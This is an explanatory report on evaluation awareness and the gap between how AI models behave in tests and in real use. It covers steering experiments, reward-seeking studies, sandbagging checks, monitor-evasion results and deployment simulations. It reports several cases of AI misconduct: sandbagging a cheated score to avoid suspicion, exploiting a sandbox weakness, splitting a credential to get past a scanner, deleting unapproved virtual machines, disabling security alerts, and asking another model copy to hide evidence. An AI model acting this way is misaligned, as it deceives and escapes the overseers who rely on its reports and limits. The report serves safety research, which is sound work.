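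| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Away from awareness | 9% | 15% |

Two of the models complied more when their test awareness was stronger. Qwen3 complied about twice as often when its test awareness was weaker. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that test awareness had been reducing harmful actions in the unedited Qwen3. The smallest differences mean little, since two percentage points on 150 tasks is three tasks. The edits also did not significantly change compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, where a judge model classified long written answers as compliant or not. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the judge may have missed partial refusals.

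The edits probably changed more than the belief about being tested, because they also changed how often the models treated the scenario as fictional. For QwQ, that rate rose from 32 to 71 per cent with one edit and fell to 7 per cent with the other. The two beliefs may have opposite effects on compliance, since a model has a reason to refuse if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct and a reason to comply if it thinks the university is made up. An edit that strengthens both beliefs could then raise compliance in one model and lower it in another, depending on which belief has more influence.

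The edits away from awareness were also allowed to be up to five times as strong as those towards it, and a large enough edit in any direction might weaken a model's refusals. That could explain some of Qwen3's increase, but not the fall in QwQ's compliance. Testing an equally strong edit in a random direction would help distinguish these explanations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes steering the model with four directions linked to evaluation awareness, using random directions as a control. One of the four contrasted a sentence describing the model as an AI being tested in a simulated conversation with one describing it as an AI talking to a user. A second contrasted fiction with reality, and the other two used prompts from Hua and colleagues, who had studied steering as a way to make models act in tests as they would in real use. The random directions came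 from sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Suppressing the "testing" direction during automated audits reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested and moderately increased its misbehaviour. Most of the increase came from cooperating with human misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects. The steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than the ordinary Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less than the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had also raised concern about test recognition, because Anthropic found that internal features linked to evaluation awareness became far more active in alignment tests during its training.

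In more targeted tests, steering made no visible difference to Opus 4.6's behaviour. With or without steering, the model almost never attempted blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and it continued to resist requests to deceive users. However, steering had not removed its awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked the blackmail test with an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. After steering, Opus 4.6 hardly ever mentioned a test, but the oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly large share of runs. The model's good conduct in those runs could still depend on that awareness.

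The oracle's figures may be too high because false alarms accumulate across tokens, as they do with a probe. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each run and counted the model as aware of the test if the oracle's description of any one token suggested a test. If the oracle made independent mistakes on 1 per cent of tokens, it would flag 39 per cent of runs in which the model was unaware. The decline in the figures after steering is better evidence than their absolute level.

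### How an effect becomes a wrong failure rate

Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more readily in deployment than the audits suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would do the same with real requests, and the protection would still apply.

The wholesaler can express the difference in a formula. Let a be the share of rehearsals in which the ledger agent suspects a test, and b the share of working nights in which it does. Let pₛ be its failure rate when it suspects a test, and pₙ its failure rate when it doesn't. The rehearsal failure rate is apₛ + (1 − a)pₙ, and the real failure rate is bpₛ + (1 − b)pₙ. If the rehearsals resemble working nights in every other respect, subtracting one from the other gives

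rehearsal rate − real rate = (a − b)(pₛ − pₙ)

Recognition therefore distorts the result only if the agent suspects a test at different rates in rehearsals and real use, and also behaves differently when it suspects one. In effect, Anthropic's second interpretation is that a and b are close.

| | Agent becomes careful when it suspects a test | Agent becomes careless when it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
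| Share of rehearsals that arouse suspicion | 60% | 60% |
| Share of working nights that arouse suspicion | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate with suspicion | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Failure rate without suspicion | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Rehearsal failure rate | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| Real failure rate | 0.55% | 0.15% |

The agent in the left-hand column behaves more safely in tests than in real use, as Fable 5.2 would if it noticed honeypots unprompted. The agent in the right-hand column behaves less safely in tests, like QwQ, which complied with more harmful requests after an edit strengthened its awareness of being tested. Hsu and Arnesen found that OpenAI's models handled safety-relevant decisions less well in tests than in real use. Recognising the tests might have contributed to this gap, but the tests and real cases could also have differed in other ways.

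An agent that recognises a test can become both more careful about reporting and more careless about overwriting data that it takes for dummy records. A combined failure rate could then be about right even though the rate for each kind of failure is wrong, so the wholesaler should compare each kind separately.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models had learned about the world, whereas a notice or a steering vector acts on one run at a time. They wanted to know whether a model was trying to do what its users and developers wanted or what would score well with its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work during reinforcement learning. These usually coincide, so a model's ordinary behaviour doesn't show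 which one it is following.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt gives unreliable results because models may treat the statement as a test. In one run, a model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the model what the grader preferred by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no examples to imitate.

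One belief was not enough. When documents stated only that the grader preferred a certain coding style, a model might adopt that style because it assumed that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments with models that they had trained to please one particular party. They then trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader G preferred a feature f and another authority D, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred its opposite. In the other copy the preferences were reversed. If R is the share of outputs with the feature, the effect of siding with the grader is

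Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D opposes it) − logit R(G opposes f, D prefers it)

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader. The logarithm prevents a feature that is already very common or very rare from hiding the effect, because its plain percentage has little room to move.

In one experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested the honesty of two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training, from a run that developed the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The model first had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish a coding task without it.

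| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Δ | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 4.2 | 68 |

The last two columns follow from the percentages. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so the late checkpoint's gap is too large to be due to chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's post on OpenAI's alignment blog, adds a second test in which a model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

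Comparing the two copies with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the original model. Both sets of documents, including the one in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Because both sets discuss honesty, this effect should largely cancel out when the copies are compared, but a subtler bias in the documents might not.

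To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model had learned to please. The method also detected the effect of training in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 trained in reward hacking, which Højmark and colleagues say matches its developers' view that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

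These experiments provide only indirect evidence about test recognition. Both copies believed that a grader existed, and they differed only in what they thought it rewarded. The results show that a model's honesty can depend on what it expects to be scored on. This makes it plausible that the same model would be less honest if it expected no scoring, but the experiments did not vary whether it expected to be scored. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

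Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model had been using that representation to earn reward.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score can require a developer to add safeguards that restrict the model. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considers it possible that a model would underperform to improve its chances of release, to reduce monitoring, or because people instructed it to.

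In the clearest case of deliberate underperformance recorded in these sources, the model was hiding that it had cheated, rather than hiding an ability. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic caught a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It reasoned about how its score would look to an inspector and lowered it accordingly, as a sandbagging model would have to do.

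Anthropic used three methods to look for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6. First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and flagged any sign of deliberate inaccuracy, refusal or unusual behaviour. Researchers reviewed the flagged transcripts by hand and found no explicit sandbagging. By the rule of three, that puts the rate of explicit sandbagging in such transcripts below about 0.3 per cent, assuming the grader missed none. The check would not catch a model that underperforms without writing down its intention.

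The second check looked at scores instead of reasoning. If a model began to sandbag partway through training, its scores on some tests might fall. Anthropic searched about 200 tasks for cases where even a fairly poor result from an earlier version (the 30th percentile) beat a fairly good result from a later one (the 70th). It found eight:

| Tasks | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Two on AI research | Scores were already close to the maximum, and the tasks were open to reward hacking |
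| Three on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Later versions refused more often; a version without safeguards scored highly |
| One on hacking | A quirk in how the model behaved with shorter contexts |
| Two more on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Not yet clear, but probably harmless variation |

This check can detect sandbagging only if measured performance declines. It would miss a model that sandbagged from the beginning, or one whose real ability grew as fast as its tendency to hide it.

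For the third check, the researchers suppressed the directions linked to evaluation awareness and refusal while the model answered questions about laboratory biology. If the model had been holding back because it recognised a test, its accuracy should have risen, but it did not change significantly. This is the most direct of the three checks because it doesn't rely on the model revealing anything. However, as in the blackmail test, the steering may have left much of the awareness in place. The questions also came from a public biology benchmark, not from the tests that determine which safeguards Anthropic must apply.

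A model could also misbehave so rarely that testers never see it, then do so once in real use. This would look the same as the intermittent failures that the wholesaler is investigating. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could plan such rare, well-timed actions, but abandoned the result because the test had clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability. The case against sandbagging in current models therefore rests mostly on a lack of evidence for it. Anthropic thinks its checks could easily miss subtle, unspoken sandbagging, though it considers it unlikely that current models would sandbag consistently without sometimes saying so.

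### Results that testers could not use

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It had received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In a joint statement with Anthropic, it reported no instances of egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but high levels of verbalised awareness of being tested. It asked readers not to count these tests as evidence for or against the model.

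Apollo Research saw Opus 4.6 behave well in runs where it often mentioned being tested. This is at most a correlation and does not show that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version over three working days and found no sabotage of research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Yet when asked, it was better than either at telling the institute's simulations from real use. The institute published its findings with a warning that evaluation awareness might have affected them. If a model recognises more tests but mentions fewer, an outside evaluator that waits for high verbalised awareness before raising doubts may raise them too late.

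Anthropic also lowered two of Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents search the web, after finding that the model had reached some answers by unintended routes. An improved detection system flagged three more such cases in the best single-agent result, and Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. In a version with several agents working together, the system flagged 11 cases. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The agents still solved eight of the 11, which shows that they could usually have managed without the leak. Cheating doesn't by itself show that a model recognised a test, since an agent can come across a leaked answer by accident.

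### Announced tests and announced monitoring

A notice announcing a test reduced Fable 5.2's cheating. In the experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues, models followed rules more often when told that their answers might be monitored. Both messages announce scrutiny, but they imply different things about consequences.

| What the agent learns | Is someone likely to inspect its work? | Do its actions have real effects? |
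|---|---|---|
| This is a benchmark | Yes | Probably not |
| All actions on this live system are logged | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing about tests or monitoring | Unknown | Unknown |

An agent that behaves well only when somebody may inspect its work should improve when told about either a benchmark or logging. An agent that takes fewer precautions when nothing is at stake should get worse only when told about a benchmark. These two influences can cancel, so a benchmark notice may produce no change on average while a logging notice still has a large effect. A benchmark notice could also have a large effect while a logging notice has none, if the model learned from training that benchmarks penalise shortcuts but learned nothing comparable about logs.

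The experiments with invented documents don't establish how monitoring affects behaviour either. Højmark and colleagues define a grader to include a monitor in real use, but their documents described the grader that scores a model's work during training. A model that adjusts its behaviour to suit that grader may respond less to a monitor that cannot affect its reward.

Another kind of experiment measures how well a model can evade a monitor when told to. In SHADE-Arena, an agent receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to complete both without looking suspicious to a weaker model that monitors it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18 per cent of runs when the monitor could read its reasoning, a higher rate than for earlier models. It mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for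 Opus 4.5. Its success rate rose to 46 per cent when it had a space for planning that the monitor couldn't see.

These figures measure how well Opus 4.6 can evade a monitor when instructed to. They don't show how often it would try to do so on its own initiative, or whether a notice about monitoring would make it behave better. They do matter for interpreting a fall in detected misconduct after such a notice, because the agent may be misbehaving less or may be hiding its misconduct better. In the wholesaler's case, comparing the ledger with the orders would distinguish these explanations, because an omission would leave the totals wrong even if the agent concealed it.

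## Observation of systems in real use

The most direct way to learn how an agent behaves outside a test is to observe it at work. Real use has the conditions that the investigator cares about and few of the cues that reveal a test. It also produces more runs than most testers could pay for. The firm that provides the ledger agent to 5,000 wholesalers gets 5,000 runs a night. If one run in 200 ends in a false report, its customers receive about 25 false reports every night.

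In real use, the right answer is often unknown. When a user asks an assistant to interpret a contract, for example, usually nobody has the correct interpretation to compare with the reply. The ledger is an exception because its totals must match the orders. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to look for signs of failure in users' responses. This can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if users notice them, and the bookkeeper would not complain about a false report that looked like all the others.

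The investigator has little control over the conditions, since users, tasks and software change from week to week. Privacy rules may also prevent the investigator from reading the conversations in which a failure occurred.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback until late August, when they became frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

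| Fault | Models | Active on Anthropic's own service | How often it struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September and was complete by 16 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Servers gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) | No published rate |
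| A compiler fault made the most probable token disappear | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus 3) | No published rate |

The routing fault affected users unevenly. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. Even if each message had a constant, independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30 per cent chance of having at least one go to the wrong server.

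The rate of misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. A tester using Google's service would have needed at least 750,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of encountering the fault.

Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the test results were noisy. A rare fault also has little effect on an average score. Suppose misrouting cut the success rate on affected requests from 80 to 40 per cent. If it affected 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall score would fall by only 0.3 points, far less than the 2.2 to 6.0 points by which Bjarnason and colleagues found identical runs of one benchmark to differ. If it affected 16 per cent,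 the score would fall by 6.4 points.

A test sent to a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing fault, so Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. Its privacy controls had also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. This protected users but left the engineers without examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

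The compiler fault was especially hard to find. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and Claude's token probabilities are calculated across many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

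The shortcut's failures also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of fault elusive.

Because the three faults overlapped, the complaints suggested a random decline in quality. Anthropic separated the faults by their symptoms, the models and platforms they affected, and the dates of its own software changes. For example, Thai characters in the middle of an English answer indicated the token-probability fault, which did not affect the Amazon and Google services. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Engineers reproduced the compiler fault in isolation with a short program, which gave the right result on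 ordinary processors.

*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that a fault had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August. Eight days later, Anthropic had confirmed the compiler fault only in Haiku 3.5. It had failed to reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, so it remained unclear whether that model was affected, but Anthropic reversed the change there as a precaution.

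### Regenerating answers to real conversations

A developer needs evidence about a new model before any real user has tried it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI gets such evidence from conversations with an older model:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
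2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions to the grader, which is another model, then count how often each one occurs.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's real use.

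They measure the error of a forecast as a ratio. If r₁ is the predicted rate and r₂ the real one, the error is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast error was a factor of 1.5. If a misbehaviour's true rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

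The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, it was right in 12 cases out of 13, while OpenAI's older test, built from real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, was right in seven. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 misbehaviours before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the software after that model's release.

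The GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, and their average statistical score was no better. Among the misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer for eight of 11, but a developer does not know before release which misbehaviours those will be.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate answers to its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect a difference in the software used to sample responses, which they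 have since corrected.

Rates in real use also varied while the model stayed the same, and for the median misbehaviour this variation was greater than the change from one model to the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may have caused some of it. A developer who compares the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the new model.

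Outside researchers cannot normally obtain a developer's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection made in 2023 and 2024. With these, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough for outsiders to make a rough check, at least for chat with OpenAI's models.

### Recognition and an unforeseen failure

Regenerated conversations are useful mainly because they contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues gave finished transcripts from GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it is being overseen.

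| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test | States awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Regenerated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |

For a classifier that answers only yes or no, AUROC is (1 + share of tests flagged − share of real conversations flagged) / 2. This gives 0.499 (no better than guessing) for the regenerated conversations and about 0.97 for the ordinary tests. Features such as exam-style questions made the ordinary tests easy to spot. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved homework or users informally trying out the model.

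These results come from one model's chats, and agents may suspect tests much more often while they work. According to Exame, a November 2026 study by OpenAI found that six models still wrote that they suspected a test in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real episodes with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared with 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test.

The unforeseen failure was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release, they found that their auditor would have revealed this behaviour beforehand. They know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Finding one fairly common failure in retrospect is limited evidence that the auditor would find others.

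A simulation can reveal a failure without accurately predicting how often it occurs in real use. The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

### Extending the method to coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tool results. This model had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only network services.

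The researchers tested this on about 120,000 real coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly chose simulations made without the extra information 11.6 per cent of the time, and those made with all of it 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so a judge not used in that process might do better.

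OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on internal coding work. This time GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, and it mistook the simulation for real use 42 per cent of the time. A monitor rated each continuation for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

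Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of such actions as 0.00251, or about one coding task in 400. A tester would need to run about 1,200 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such action, according to the detection formula. An employee who gave the agent 20 tasks a day could expect one about every 20 working days. But the monitor judged only the last turn of each session, so the risk over a long session may be higher.

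During live internal use, OpenAI saw about the same increase over GPT-5.5 as in the simulation. This supports the comparison between the two models more than it supports the exact figure of 0.25 per cent. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and may have destroyed unsaved changes.

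Simulation is much less informative about rarer events. At a rate of 0.25 per cent, 10,000 simulated tasks would contain about 25 serious cases, enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 0.16 and 0.37 per cent. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the same simulation would have only a 10 per cent chance of containing even one case. OpenAI says that its chat simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as importance sampling does, but this would still miss dangers that arise only from new abilities or new kinds of use.

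The method's final step, checking forecasts against real rates, can also easily become impossible. After making its GPT-5.5 forecasts, OpenAI changed its simulation software so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the real rates.

### Failures that appeared only in limited use

A developer can also release a model to a few people, monitor it closely and be ready to withdraw it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this internally with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company's pre-release tests, many of them suited to shorter tasks, had missed some of the behaviour that appeared during this limited use.

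In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The benchmark's public instructions told participants to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its restricted environment, then used it to submit its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the restriction.

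In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran. Checking each action separately might have found nothing wrong, because the purpose was clear only from the sequence of actions. The model stated in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was avoiding the scanner, so it had not hidden that purpose from people.

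The two tasks show that a persistent model has more opportunities to find a way around a restriction when the work is long. Both involved evaluations, so they do not show how a model behaves when it is unaware of any test. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that checked the whole course of a run and could pause it until the user had reviewed what was happening.

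Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over several weeks of limited use. A reader cannot use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious evasion without the number of runs. Tests built from past incidents are also best at catching repeats of those incidents, so monitoring had to continue.

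OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that monitoring internal work has limits. Its researchers' work differs from what customers do, the monitors can miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents OpenAI from learning what the model would have done next. Some failures come from misunderstandings that a test designer would be unlikely to imagine. For example, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off.

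### How far developers trust their own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that behaviour in tests is not enough evidence on its own. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, without current measurements detecting it. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing them on transcripts of real internal work. It also intends to keep arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring in real use.

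OpenAI takes a similar position in *How we measure alignment*, which was in the news on 3 December 2026. It says that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool results, invented data and obstacles that look deliberately placed. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI applies this warning to its own simulations too, because a real task can still come with unconvincing tool results.

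The headline of AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) goes slightly further than OpenAI's statement. It presents adaptation as an established trend, while OpenAI describes it as a concern that could make a model look better or worse than it is. In experiments by Hsu and Arnesen, telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

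Signs that models recognise tests do not increase steadily from one model to the next. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI warned that the newer model might be recognising tests without saying so. Later, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models should be assumed to always recognise tests. This is a cautious assumption for a developer to plan around, but one comparison between two models cannot establish that it is true.

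### Whether monitoring becomes a cue

If developers rely more on monitoring because models recognise tests, models may learn to recognise the monitoring instead. Anthropic's Risk Report also raises this possibility. Models may understand how they are overseen better than researchers believe, which would weaken confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in that oversight.

An agent can notice a monitor that blocks its actions or pauses its run, but silent logging gives it no cue during the run. When the scanner stopped OpenAI's long-running model, the model used that information to find a way round the block within the same run. A model could also learn about monitoring from its training, so even a silent monitor might affect its behaviour.

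A fall in alerts can mean less misbehaviour or better concealment. Suppose serious violations occur in 0.25 per cent of tasks and the monitor catches 80 per cent of them, so it correctly flags 0.20 per cent of tasks. If the flagged share later falls to 0.10 per cent, violations may have halved, or the monitor may now catch only 40 per cent of them. METR (2026) therefore says that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies than GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that ordinary pre-release tests by outsiders cannot rule out successful evasion, because ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

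A developer can estimate the share of violations its monitor catches by planting known violations in transcripts and counting how many the monitor flags. The estimate will be too high if the planted violations are more obvious than those an agent tries to hide.

The ledger supplier can find false reports without a monitor, by comparing the ledgers with the orders, so it could measure the effect of monitoring directly. Each night it could silently record every run but tell the agent about the recording at a randomly chosen half of its customers. Detecting a fall in false reports from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent takes about 9,400 runs in each group, which 5,000 customers would provide in four nights. If the notice reduced false reports, the supplier would know that the agent responds to announced monitoring and that the runs without the notice give the better estimate of its usual failure rate.

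## A worked investigation that combines the kinds of evidence

In an invented case, the firm that supplies the ledger agent to 5,000 wholesalers moves it to a new language model after 300 tests without a false report of success. Once the new version is in real use, a program compares every customer's ledger with the day's orders. Over four nights it finds 100 false reports in 20,000 jobs, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. Real systems misbehave at similar rates. Transformer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to in 0.25 per cent of coding tasks.

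The 300 clean tests prove little, because an agent that fails 0.5 per cent of tests has a 22 per cent chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of passing them all. The firm therefore runs 2,000 new tests, a number it fixes in advance. Each uses a different set of invented orders, and the same program checks the result. At the 0.5 per cent failure rate seen in real use, the firm would expect 10 false reports, but it finds two. There would be two or fewer only about 0.3 per cent of the time at that rate, so the agent almost certainly fails less often in tests than in real use. Its failure rate in the new tests is 0.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.36 per cent.

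### What could explain the gap

Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Example | What the firm should see if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | Real ledgers are longer and contain refunds | Copies of real orders fail in about 0.5% of runs, even on the test servers |
| Different servers or environment | The connection to a real ledger drops more often | Invented orders fail more often on the live servers, and failures cluster by server or by hour |
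| Disturbance by instruments | The test software retries failed writes | Test failures become more common when the firm removes that software, although the agent never sees it |
| Recognition of the test | Invented customer names give the test away | Changing only the cues changes the failure rate |

Several of these may be true at once, each accounting for part of the gap.

A large gap between simulated and real results is not enough reason to suspect recognition. Williams and colleagues attribute their 21-fold underestimate of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, a much larger gap than the firm's, mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Recognition is an unlikely cause, since an earlier model in the same series took simulated and real conversations for tests about equally often.

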